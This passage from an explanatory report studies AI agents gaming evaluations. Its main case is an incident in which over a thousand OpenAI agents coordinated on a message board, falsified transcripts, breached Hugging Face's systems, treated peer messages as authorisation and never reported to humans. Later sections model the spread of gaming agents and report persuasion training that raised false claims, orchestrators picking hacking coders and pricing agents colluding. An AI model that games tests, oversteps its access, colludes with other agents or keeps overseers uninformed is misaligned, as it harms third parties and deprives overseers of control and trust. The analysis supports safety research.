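All the agents also believed they faced the same scorer. A trick for one task would help only the few agents with that task, but a way to fool the scorer would help all of them, so it made sense to divide up the search for one. Sharing also had little downside for an agent, because another agent's success didn't make its own task harder.

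Within hours, the agents found a cheat that produced the correct flag for any task. They could have passed by submitting those flags, because OpenAI's version of ExploitGym didn't check how they had obtained them. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the scorer would check this. They spent days trying to fool the nonexistent check, and they attacked Hugging Face largely because they hoped to find information about it there.

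The board helped the mistake persist. The agent that started it told its successor as fact that the scorer was strict about how agents got the flag. Agents warned newcomers not to look at the flags for their own tasks, because they thought seeing one would "poison" an agent's transcript and disqualify it. A shared record can therefore spread a false belief about the evaluator as easily as a working hack, and here the false belief did more damage.

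Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack around its busiest hour. An agent could give several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
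| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target software | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. If the labels are roughly right, most agents joined because they thought the attack might help them pass the test, and fewer joined to help the others.

### Division of labour and sacrifice

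About ten hours after the main board began, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger computing budget. The founder, whose budget was running down, sent it a file of notes on everything tried so far. The newcomer became the board's most important coordinator. While active, it sent about 10% of all assignments, and the agents that received them often passed on parts of the work. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

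Other agents specialised in finding credentials, building tools or keeping the group organised. They developed rules for claiming a job, asking others to hold off and vetoing a plan. Some agents impersonated others, in at least one case by accident, and at least 19 agents then began signing their messages cryptographically. Their coordination was often clumsy. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. Another complained that other agents had ignored its requests to pause.

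Some of the group's experiments could ruin the run of the agent performing them. Early on, one agent volunteered for a test that might crash its own environment, announced what it was about to do, and never reported back. Over the next ten minutes, the others concluded that the damage was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the test. Later, the coordinator assigned some agents to recruit volunteers with little budget left. One volunteer had to accept "permadeath", and a recruiter told another volunteer that its sacrifice would "save hundreds".

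The volunteers often believed they had little to lose, because they had already seen their flag and thought the scorer would fail them. One wrote: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." But that agent still had a very large budget. Wijk and colleagues found many agents helping others with no clear benefit to their own task, and did not notice any trying to free-ride on the group's work. However, the agent that first proposed one type of risky experiment cancelled its own version minutes before submitting, because it judged that the danger to its score outweighed the value of the information.

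### "Peers doing it"

Agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One admitted this, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another stopped because it thought it should not harm a real company's systems, but resumed when a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It treated the message as authorisation, although the sender had no authority to give it.

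This resembles the permission effect in Vaid's experiments, where agents took a teammate's accepted cheat as a sign that the team tolerated cheating. Here, the agents supplied the approval themselves, without a program labelling anything as accepted.

The group could also discourage bad behaviour. One agent asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset from a computer that the agents had hacked. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent obeyed. A few agents left the board or refused to join the attack because they considered it unethical.

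No agent is known to have reported the problem to a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. Some of these agents thought reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to do it. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1% chance of alerting OpenAI, the chance that none would do so was about 6 in a million. Either the true chance was far lower or the agents' silence was strongly correlated, as one would expect when most of them ran the same model. Either way, having so many potential whistleblowers didn't protect OpenAI.

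### Rediscovery, copying and training

The agents seem to have come to behave alike partly by finding the same ideas independently, partly by copying them from the board and partly by learning them in training.

The clearest cases of independent discovery involve the agents' ways of communicating. The founder of the main board did not know about an earlier board. On 9 July, an agent created a personal mailbox on the main board, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent had the same idea, apparently on its own, because the main list of messages had become too long. About eight hours after that, another agent created a mailbox, and within minutes yet another had looked at it and copied the pattern. An observer who saw only the finished mailboxes could not have told which were inventions and which were copies. Even the board's founder mistakenly thought that many agents had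 discovered messaging at once, when its own messages had prompted them.

The agents' attempts to falsify their transcripts show how much packaging can affect whether a technique spreads. At least three agents seem to have faked part of a transcript before the technique became popular, but their versions did not spread. The version that did spread came with ready-to-run code, and by the end of 9 July at least 30 agents had faked something. Wijk and colleagues found faked entries, all apparently small tests, in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. They suggest that the earlier versions may have failed to spread because nobody packaged them well, though one of the three agents also stopped running about 22 seconds after it succeeded.

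The attack is the strongest evidence of copying. On the morning of 11 July, about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part. Then one agent found a way to get data from Hugging Face's servers, another reproduced it and posted the result, and participation rose to more than 90%. The 90% refers to 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Their model and tasks had not changed that morning, so the new posts are by far the most likely reason for the jump.

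The wipe on 6 July accidentally tested the role of training. It erased every message on the old board, so the agents that started again on 8 July could not have got the idea by reading it. They still rebuilt the board within two days, using a completely different mechanism, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). Deleting a shared record doesn't remove whatever leads agents to create one.

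OpenAI says it trained these agents while the earlier board existed. In one training run that contributed to the main model, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI concludes that training reinforced the behaviour and probably made a message board a more obvious idea. This is plausible, but agents had invented a board in May, when there was no earlier one to learn from. To separate the effect of training from fresh discovery, researchers would have to compare the model with a similar one that never encountered a board in training.

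### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI identifies four patterns that contributed to the incident: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. Training had rewarded some of this behaviour. In one case, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it into its submission and received a high reward. Attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common over the same training run.

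OpenAI traces the unauthorised communication to multi-agent training. It trains its models to delegate parts of a task to subagents and exchange information with them through an official tool. OpenAI believes the models generalised from this and began to collaborate through improvised channels when the tool was switched off. A researcher at OpenAI suggested to Wijk and colleagues that the same training might explain why agents accepted assignments from strangers so readily, but this was outside the scope of their investigation.

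The Cooperative AI Foundation says that how worried we should be depends on why the agents coordinated. If subagent training accounts for most of the behaviour, developers can change that training. It would be more worrying if agents had learned from ordinary reinforcement learning that coordinating raises their scores, because they could learn this in many kinds of training. The Foundation notes that Anthropic's Mythos 5 agents also used public code repositories to coordinate across separate runs in a test by AISI, so the problem is not unique to OpenAI. But Anthropic probably uses similar subagent training, so the second case doesn't settle which kind of training caused the behaviour.

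### Whether the group was worse than its members

The Cooperative AI Foundation argues more broadly that safety often fails to carry over from single agents to groups. A group may lack a safety property that all its members have, or have dangerous abilities that none of them has alone. In the Foundation's clearest example, a hacking group that used Claude for espionage in 2025 split the work into subtasks that looked harmless, so Claude agents carried out each one without recognising the whole operation. The Foundation also cites a proof-of-concept in which agents that individually accept human correction resist it as a group. In work by Shen and colleagues, which it cites too, organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model did alone.

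The OpenAI incident is less clear evidence for this argument. As the Foundation notes, the agents were probably already looking for ways to cheat when they found the board, though the group may have given them a reason to go further. The jump from 20% to 90% participation shows that the board changed what those agents did, but not how it would have affected an agent working honestly.

There is better evidence that the group gave its members new abilities. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them for everyone. Wijk and colleagues think the agents on the board reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, partly because some experiments required one agent to sacrifice its run while others watched. However, the agents never found a general way past the scorer they imagined, and much of the coordination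 may have been wasted. In a separate Anthropic test cited by the Foundation, coordinated agents found about as many software vulnerabilities as independent agents did with the same amount of computation. The Foundation replies that coordination helps a real attack more than it helps a search through code, since attackers can act in parallel before defenders respond.

The Foundation also expects rogue groups to become more ambitious than the agents that form them. Agents with difficult goals are more likely to get stuck and seek help, and each attempt to shut a group down leaves behind its most persistent agents. The first reason fits the incident, since most of the agents on the board were stuck. But the group kept to the modest goal of passing a test, even after it gained access to another company's systems.

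### A rare accident or a warning

OpenAI's technical report calls the incident an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from peers. The conditions were unusual. OpenAI had switched off safeguards that normally block hacking so that it could measure the models' full abilities. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. In some later tests, a model compromised outside systems less than a hundredth as often when it ran with the instructions and software of OpenAI's public products.

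That factor is reassuring about ordinary use, but it may not carry over directly to a group. If only a hundredth as many agents were willing, a message board might never get started. But a public product can have millions of users, so a hundredth of the original rate could still leave enough willing agents to find each other if they shared a service. The other 5% of the agents in the attack ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public, although these copies also had reduced safeguards.

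In a personal essay that does not speak for the other investigators, Cotra is much more alarmed than OpenAI, which described the incident as an outlier. Cotra wrote that it felt more than halfway from the reward hacks known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. Those hacks typically involved one agent editing a test or reading an answer file, whereas here more than a thousand agents carried on research projects that outlasted individual runs. Cotra expects that within about six months, frontier agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group running inside an AI company. Such a group could recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to catch it.

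The incident supports the first part of this argument, about scale and cooperation, much better than the part about hiding from people. The agents worked hard to deceive an automated scorer but rarely reasoned about avoiding human detection. Cotra answers that they could easily have hidden more if they had been trying to fool human investigators, and that a later group might leave fewer traces. So the disagreement is largely about whether the agents' persistence in cheating on a test would ever turn into a lasting effort to escape control, which this one incident can't settle because the agents pursued only the test.

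The investigation also had serious limits. It covered events only up to 13 July, although agents later compromised more of OpenAI's own systems before the company stopped the tests. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they made some editorial decisions partly to keep companies willing to invite outside investigators, though they stand by their conclusions. They estimate that their transcripts covered slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board, but OpenAI had selected the transcripts by searching for signs of the board or the attack. The investigation had no comparison group of agents that had the same impossible tasks but never found the board, so nobody can calculate how much the board increased cheating.

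The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them, spending roughly $400,000 in computing credits. Sol made errors that they sometimes took a while to notice, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. It was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

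## How competition favours agents that game the measure

Selection can make a shortcut common even if no agent learns it from another. Suppose a company has two programming agents and gives more work to whichever passes more tests. One agent hacks some of the tests and the other works honestly. Neither agent changes, but the one that hacks passes more tests, gets more work and soon writes most of the company's code. Customers who pick the top model on a leaderboard can have the same effect.

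### How fast gaming agents gain ground

The replicator model, which biologists use to describe natural selection, gives the speed of this process. Let $x$ be the share of work that goes to gaming agents. Suppose honest agents score 1 on the proxy metric, gaming agents score $1+s$, and each group's share grows in proportion to its score. In the next round the gaming agents' share is

$$x_{\text{next}}=\frac{(1+s)\,x}{1+s\,x}.$$

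The ratio of work done by gaming agents to work done by honest ones, $x/(1-x)$, is therefore multiplied by $1+s$ each round, much as the odds of a hack grow during a model's training. If $s$ is 0.1, gaming agents that start with 1% of the work have half of it after about 48 rounds, and 99% after another 48.

| Gaming agents' advantage on the proxy | Rounds to grow from 1% to 50% |
|---|---|
| 1% | 462 |
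| 5% | 94 |
| 10% | 48 |
| 50% | 11 |
| 100% | 7 |

A round lasts until people or software choose again. Forty-eight rounds take four years if customers reconsider their supplier once a month, but only about seven weeks if a program reassigns work every day.

Gaming agents have a much larger advantage when the work is harder. If they pass every test and honest agents pass 90%, $s$ is about 0.11. If honest agents pass only 20%, $s$ is 4, and gaming agents' share of the work grows from 1% to half in three rounds.

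Now add an audit that looks at real quality. Suppose it catches a gaming agent with probability $a$ in each round, and being caught costs the agent $c$, measured in rounds of an honest agent's earnings. The odds then multiply by $1+s-ac$, so gaming loses ground when

$$ac>s.$$

With an advantage of 0.1 and a 2% chance of getting caught, the penalty has to exceed five rounds of earnings. If an agent can lose only what it earned in the current round, the audit has to catch it more than 9% of the time. If audits also wrongly penalise honest agents with probability $b$, the condition becomes $(a-b)c>s$, so harsh penalties achieve little if the auditor can barely tell the two kinds of agent apart.

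The model treats $a$ as fixed, which is optimistic. Some gaming agents will be harder to catch than others, and those are more likely to survive audits. Over many rounds, the average chance of catching a gaming agent could fall even if no agent tries to hide anything.

### Models trained to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether competing for an audience makes language models more deceptive. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote competing versions. GPT-4o-mini then read the versions and voted as each of 20 characters with different life stories. El and Zou trained the model to imitate the winning version. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the characters thought of each version.

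Selection here acted on messages, and the model learned from the winning ones. A market could produce a similar result without any training if sellers with more persuasive models gained customers.

El and Zou compared each trained model with its original version on 1,024 new items per task. GPT-4o checked the messages for false claims, even though the models' instructions told them to stay truthful. These are the results for the second training method:

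| Task and model | Win rate against the original | False claims before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one example, the original pitch for a watch case did not mention the material. After training, the pitch advertised "soft and flexible silicone material", which was not in the product description.

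False claims rose in five of the six rows, but some of the rises are tiny. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14.0% is Llama's rise from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches in 1,024. It could easily be noise, since GPT-4o's figure for the original model varied between 1.76% and 2.54% over three runs. There is much stronger evidence of a rise in Qwen's social media posts, where the rate of false claims was at most 1.8% in every run before training and at least 4.6% in every run after it.

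The results also depend on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with characters defined by age, sex, education, income and where they lived. The trained models still won more votes. The 20 comparisons also covered populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. Harmful content fell in seven of them, compared with two for the first audience, but populism and misleading sales claims still rose on average.

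False claims can't have won most of the extra votes in the sales task. Llama's rate of false pitches rose by 0.3 percentage points, while its win rate rose by 5.9. Even if every additional false pitch had turned a certain loss into a certain win, that would explain only about a twentieth of the gain. The rest must have come from better writing or from exaggeration too vague for GPT-4o to flag. A seller who removed the false pitches would probably have kept nearly all the extra sales. By the same reasoning, false claims could explain up to about two-fifths of the gain for Qwen's social media posts.

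El and Zou also showed people pairs of product descriptions, one from the trained Llama model and one from the original. People preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the rate in the simulation. This shows that the persuasion works on people, but not that they would forgive the false claims. El and Zou point out that real users can check facts elsewhere and may punish fabrication.

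### When software chooses the agents

Companies increasingly let one model, an orchestrator, choose which other models do the work. Hu and colleagues used small models trained to hack in their experiments on copying. They also tested whether an orchestrator would favour a hacker. For each programming task, the orchestrator picked one of four anonymously labelled coders: a hacking model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.7. It was shown each coder's past programs, how often they had passed the leaky tests, and an invented size and price. It was instructed to get tasks solved correctly without wasting money. In the control condition, a clean model from the same family replaced the hacker, with the same label and price.

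Several orchestrators chose the hacker more often than its clean counterpart, even though they could read the hacked programs. They still did so when Hu and colleagues removed the sizes and prices and asked only for correct solutions. The effect was not universal, and four coders make a very small market. But this is nearly pure selection, because no coder learned anything and only the record changed from task to task.

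Selection can also increase copying, because an agent that receives more work puts more of its code into the shared record, where other agents can imitate it.

Hu and colleagues ran a second test in which all four coders solved the same task and another model, the aggregator, wrote the team's final answer. This time the three honest coders were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The aggregator saw every program and whether it had passed. When the hacker's program was the only one that passed, Claude Opus 4.7 delivered a hack in 42.7% of cases with the Gemma hacker, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 34.5% with the Qwen hacker. Four of the fourteen aggregators never delivered a hack. When at least one honest program also passed, every aggregator delivered a hack in less than 1% of cases.

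In that last condition, the hack and the honest program had both passed the tests, so the results could not be used to tell them apart. The aggregators presumably read the code and preferred the real solution. Competition therefore worked well when an honest rival had succeeded and the chooser looked at the work itself. On tasks that every honest agent fails, the hack has no such rival. These are also the tasks where gaming has its largest advantage in the replicator model.

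### How selection could produce bad science

Researchers have studied the same process in science, where universities hire and promote people partly by counting their publications. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, built a model in which methods get worse even though no scientist cheats or responds to incentives.

The model has 100 laboratories. Each chooses hypotheses, of which 10% are true, tests them, and publishes the positive results. A laboratory's effort $e$, on a scale from 1 to 100, determines how carefully it works. More effort means fewer studies but also fewer false positives. A laboratory starts a new study in a given period with probability $1-0.2\log_{10}e$. If it detects true effects 80% of the time, it mistakes a false hypothesis for a true one with probability

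$$\alpha=\frac{0.8}{1+0.2\,e}.$$

A laboratory with an effort of 75 starts a study in 62.5% of periods and has a false-positive rate of 5%, while one with an effort of 1 starts a study in every period and has a false-positive rate of 67%. The high-effort laboratory publishes about 0.08 papers per period, of which 36% are wrong. The low-effort laboratory publishes 0.68, almost nine times as many, and 88% are wrong.

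In these simulations, one of the older laboratories closes in each period. The most successful of ten randomly chosen laboratories then founds a new one, which inherits its founder's methods with occasional small changes. Effort fell to the bottom of the scale, and false findings came to dominate the literature.

Smaldino and McElreath also looked for signs of this in real research. They collected 44 reviews of statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real effect, in papers from 1960 to 2011. The average power to detect small effects was only 24%, and it did not improve despite repeated calls for larger studies. This fits the model, but it doesn't show that selection was the cause. Scientists may also run small studies to save money or because they misunderstand statistics.

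In Smaldino and McElreath's model, having laboratories repeat each other's studies slowed the collapse of effort but did not prevent it. This was true even when half of all studies were replications and the penalty for a failed replication was 100 times the value of a paper. With enough replication, careful laboratories did better on average than careless ones. But some careless laboratories escaped detection by luck and had the highest scores of all, so they founded the new laboratories.

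When customers all pick the agent with the highest score, adding competitors can make them more likely to pick one that games the measure. Suppose 5% of agents game it, audits catch half of them, and those that escape outscore every honest agent. The chance that the top scorer among $n$ agents is gaming the measure is then $1-0.975^n$, which is 22% for 10 agents and 92% for 100. The risk rises this way even if penalties are so severe that gaming leaves an agent worse off on average.

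The collapse also happens under less extreme competition. In *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019) used a related model in which each laboratory's chance of founding a new one was proportional to its publications. The results were only slightly less dramatic.

### Objections to the science model

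The model's main conclusion has held up mathematically. Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the model from its written description and found a coding error that affected one figure. In the corrected version, laboratories did almost nothing but replications for a while, because careless replications were easy to publish, and then went back to careless new research.

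The more serious objection is to the assumption that effort only slows a laboratory down. Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, argue that effort also helps scientists find better hypotheses, for example by working out a theory first. In their version, the hypotheses of a laboratory that makes the minimum effort are true 1% of the time, and great effort can raise this to nearly 25%. Since true hypotheses more often give publishable results, effort now also increases output. Effort rose over time, and the false positive rate stayed close to the minimum the methods allowed.

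Bad science remained stable in this model too, so a field could settle into good or bad science depending on where it started. Good work survived only when it helped a laboratory score well. When Stewart and Plotkin gave every laboratory a 25% chance of a true hypothesis without any effort, science deteriorated again.

The same distinction should apply to AI agents. An agent that carefully studies a programming problem will usually pass more tests, so careful work can compete with hacking. An agent that writes posts for engagement benefits much less from checking its facts.

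Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018), in *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research quality*, added random audits to the original model. Without audits, 0.2% of simulations avoided the collapse. Auditing 1.35% of papers raised this to 71%, and auditing 1.94% raised it to 95%. So few audits were enough mainly because Barnett and colleagues assumed that an audited laboratory, its parent and its offspring would all work more carefully afterwards. When laboratories did not change their behaviour, only 0.4% of simulations avoided the collapse, although auditors still closed the worst laboratories they examined. The audits also failed completely when laboratories began with an effort of 50 or less.

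The first condition may be easier to meet with AI agents than with scientists, because one repair can reach every copy of a model. The second condition is a reason to start auditing before gaming becomes common.

### Competitors who also care about the goal

The laboratories in Smaldino and McElreath's model can't choose to do good work for its own sake. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) gives competitors that choice. The argument covers any system that ranks people by an imperfect measure, such as schools with standardised tests or hospitals that count patients.

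In this model, an agent decides how hard to work by weighing the gain from beating its rivals on the proxy against its intrinsic incentive to serve the real goal. Agents with low proxy scores risk being eliminated and replaced by new agents that copy the winners' practices with slight changes.

Braganza represents the proxy and the goal as two directions with an angle $\gamma$ between them, and measures the quality of the proxy as $\cos\gamma$. At 60°, the quality is 0.5, and an agent that cares only about its score still does some good. At 90°, its work does nothing for the goal, and beyond 90° it does harm.

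Selection alone pushed practices all the way towards the proxy, but the intrinsic incentive held them back, so the system settled between the proxy and the goal. In an earlier version of the model, Braganza (2018, *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*) found that the resting point depended on the quality of the proxy and the strength of the intrinsic incentive. Agents worked hardest when competition was moderate. Even then, competition could keep agents from pursuing a goal they all shared, which Braganza calls lock-in.

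The result depends on the model's assumption that people have a conscience, and nobody has measured how strong that conscience is in most professions. For AI agents, the nearest equivalent is training to refuse to game their tests. Developers can strengthen this training, but if it lowers an agent's scores, they lose customers to rivals that leave it out.

### When buyers learn the true quality

However, Braganza notes that economists often assume market selection weeds out bad incentives, because a company that rewards its staff for the wrong thing will lose to one that doesn't. By the same argument, a business that buys an agent that games the measure would get faulty work and have to switch agents or lose customers.

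Braganza objects that this requires a higher level of competition that rewards the real goal. Whole societies don't compete that way, and the profits that decide which companies survive are themselves an imperfect measure. The objection is strong for society as a whole but weaker for an ordinary purchase, where the buyer often finds out what they got.

Losing repeat customers can easily outweigh the gain from gaming a score. Suppose an honest agent wins 100 new customers a month and keeps 90% of its customers each month. A gaming agent wins 110 but keeps only 80%, because some customers notice the bad work. The honest agent ends up with about 1,000 customers and the gaming agent with 550. If customers can't tell the difference, both keep 90% and the gaming agent ends up with 1,100.

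More generally, suppose a share $q$ of customers choose by true quality, on which gaming agents are worse by $d$, while the rest choose by the proxy. Gaming agents then gain ground only if

$$(1-q)\,s>q\,d.$$

If gaming agents have a proxy advantage of 0.1 and a quality disadvantage of 0.3, their overall advantage disappears when a quarter of customers know the quality of what they are buying. The other customers benefit from these informed choices without checking anything themselves.

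That protection weakens if quality takes a long time to show. With an advantage of 0.1 and monthly choices, the ratio of gaming agents to honest ones grows about tenfold in two years. If faults in an agent's code surface only after that, gaming agents will have grown from 1% to 9% of the total before reputation has any effect. Reputation also works only if customers recognise the supplier next time. A large AI company has its name on every copy of its model and a lot to lose, but a small seller can rename its agent and start again.

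Buyers also have little reason to punish gaming that harms someone else. A customer who receives a plastic watch case instead of a silicone one can return it and leave a bad review, but a reader who enjoys a false news story may never notice a loss, and the harm falls on the public. El and Zou make this point about both deceptive products and disinformation, and add that companies may face consequences for such harms only when a court finds them liable.

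Liability works like the audit in the replicator model. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices, and El and Zou used it as the basis for their check on sales pitches. A lawsuit or fine deters gaming only if someone can trace the harm to the agent and prove the case. If that happens once in 200 times and gaming gives an advantage of 0.1, the penalty must exceed 20 rounds of earnings.

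The economists' reply is therefore convincing for an agent that books flights, because the customer learns at the airport whether the ticket exists, but much weaker for an agent that reviews software for security flaws. A careless review can look just like a careful one until somebody attacks the software. The people whose data is then stolen may never have chosen the agent.

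## What happens when agents are optimised against each other

Most of the shortcuts described so far exploited a measure that doesn't react to being exploited. A faulty test accepts the same wrong answer no matter how many programs agents write to pass it. But an agent's score often depends on what other agents do. A seller's profit depends on its rivals' prices, and an essay's grade may depend on the model that marks it. These other agents can learn to resist a trick, fall for it, or join in because they gain from it too.

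### Five ways for agents to trip each other up

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) sorts multi-agent failures into five types, revising a list from 2018. In a multi-agent failure, an agent that can do well in some settings hurts its own results because of what other agents do. This can happen without anyone intending harm. Every agent works from a simplified model of its surroundings, and many of these models leave out the other agents.

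In accidental steering, several agents together push a system past a point none would have reached alone. Suppose a fish stock collapses if boats take more than 100 tonnes a year. Eight fleets that each take 20 tonnes from their own waters will take 160 tonnes in total and destroy the stock, although each catch looks safe. Manheim's software example is a pair of pricing programs on Amazon that raised the price of a biology book to tens of millions of dollars. One program set its price just below the other's, and the other set its price about 27% above the first's, so the price rose by roughly 27% each cycle.

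A coordination failure is a clash between agents whose goals are compatible. Scientists competing for a fixed pool of grants can spend so much effort on applications that less research gets done. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes AI agents that had to get jobs through a system with limited bandwidth. With no way to coordinate, they flooded it with requests, using programs that tried to get a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

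In adversarial optimisation, one agent seeks out cases that another agent's model handles badly. The energy company Enron did this, legally, by timing maintenance to raise the prices that an automated electricity market calculated. The prompt revision that a judge model rated favourably because of certain words had a similar effect, although no agent had planned it.

An agent can also feed another agent false evidence, such as fake reviews, or hide true evidence from it. Manheim calls these input spoofing and filtering. Discouraging unhappy customers from leaving a review is filtering, as is a customer-service agent omitting the rating link when a customer is angry.

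The fifth type, goal co-option, requires the attacker to control a system that the other agent runs on or relies on. The attacker can then change that agent's reward, data or output. One example is a hack that makes a test report show failed tests as passes, where the victim is the evaluator.

All five types have therefore occurred at least in experiments. Manheim wrote in 2019 that the failures seen until then had been minimally disruptive, and expected them to get worse as agents became more sophisticated. Manheim also acknowledges that the list leaves out groups of agents that coordinate to manipulate a system. A successful cartel wouldn't count as a failure under the definition, because all its members do better, even though its customers lose.

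### Software that learns to keep prices high

Companies have let software set prices for years, so pricing offers the best field evidence on how deployed optimisers affect each other. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They had no list of the stations that used it, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how a station set its prices, such as how many times a day it changed them. Average margins rose by about 9% after adoption, but only at stations with competitors nearby. In markets with two stations, margins didn't change if only one station adopted the software and rose by 28% if both did.

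Stations without competitors didn't gain, which suggests the software wasn't just predicting demand better. The rise also began about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which would fit programs that slowly learned not to undercut each other. But Assad and colleagues couldn't look inside the software, so the mechanism is an inference.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed in simulation how it could work. They used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning in which a program keeps a running estimate of how much profit each price will eventually bring, given the prices in the last round. The programs had no way to communicate and no instruction to cooperate. Calvano and colleagues measured the result as

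$$\Delta=\frac{\bar\pi-\pi^{N}}{\pi^{M}-\pi^{N}},$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average profit after learning, $\pi^{N}$ the profit under ordinary competition, and $\pi^{M}$ the profit if the sellers acted as a single monopoly. With two sellers, $\Delta$ was typically between 70% and 90%. It fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and over the next several rounds both gradually raised their prices back to the earlier level. Two programs that had merely got stuck at a high price wouldn't have reacted like this.

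The economics of why such punishment works is standard. Suppose $n$ identical sellers share a monopoly profit of $\Pi$ per round, and each values the next round's profit at a fraction $\delta$ of this round's. A seller that keeps to the high price earns $\Pi/n$ each round, which is worth $\Pi/[n(1-\delta)]$ in total. If it undercuts the others slightly, it takes the whole $\Pi$ once and nothing afterwards, because a price war follows. Keeping the price high is therefore at least as profitable if

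$$\delta\ge 1-\frac{1}{n}.$$

The minimum $\delta$ is 0.5 for two sellers and 0.875 for eight. Software that changes prices several times a day loses almost nothing by waiting for the next round, so its $\delta$ is close to 1 and easily meets the condition. A cartel could therefore last, but the sellers would still have to form one.

Q-learning agents took hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle on prices above the competitive level, and no shop could afford that much practice on real customers. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), GPT-4 agents told to maximise long-run profit in a very similar market reached such prices within a few hundred rounds. Innocent-looking changes to the instructions had a large effect on prices. For example, prices were lower, though still above the competitive level, when the prompt added that undercutting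 competitors usually brings more sales. In their written plans, the agents also expressed concern about starting a price war.

Anthropic ran a pricing game with three to eight newer agents, each with a wholesale cost of 10 and the goal of maximising its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny, which Anthropic also counts as collusion. Matching prices alone don't prove collusion, since sellers with equal costs also end up at the same price under fierce competition, so it is important to check how far the shared price is above 10.

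Economists still dispute whether the simulated results count as collusion. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, argue that high prices can come from programs that stop experimenting too early and never discover that undercutting would be profitable. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that prices can approach the monopoly level even if neither program punishes the other. Buyers pay the same whatever the cause, but the cause affects the forecast. Better algorithms should bring prices down if the cause is clumsy learning, but may keep them up more reliably if it is learned punishment. GPT-4 reached high prices quickly, which is some evidence that clumsy learning is not the full explanation.

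### Whether a cartel is a reward hack

The owner of a petrol station wants profit and the software delivers it, so from the owner's point of view there is no hack. But profit is a proxy for what society wants. We let companies pursue it because competition usually forces them to earn it by offering something worth buying.

Suppose a product costs $10 to supply, and 100 people would each buy one, with the most they would pay spread evenly between $10 and $30. If competition holds the price at $11, 95 people buy and the sellers make $95 in profit. If the sellers collude to charge $20, 50 people buy and the profit is $500. The buyers' benefit, meaning what the product is worth to them minus what they pay, falls from about $900 to $250. The sellers gain $405 and the buyers lose about $650, so the total benefit falls by about $250. Because raising the price increases profit while reducing the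 total benefit, profit is a hackable proxy for total benefit under Skalse and colleagues' definition.

So the same behaviour can be a success for the company that deploys the agent and a reward hack by the public's measure, and companies may not remove such shortcuts out of self-interest. A company that finds its coding agent faking tests has a reason to fix it, because it is paying for broken software. But if its pricing agent is tacitly colluding with competitors' agents, the company has no comparable reason to intervene unless it fears a court case.

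### Cartels among vending machines

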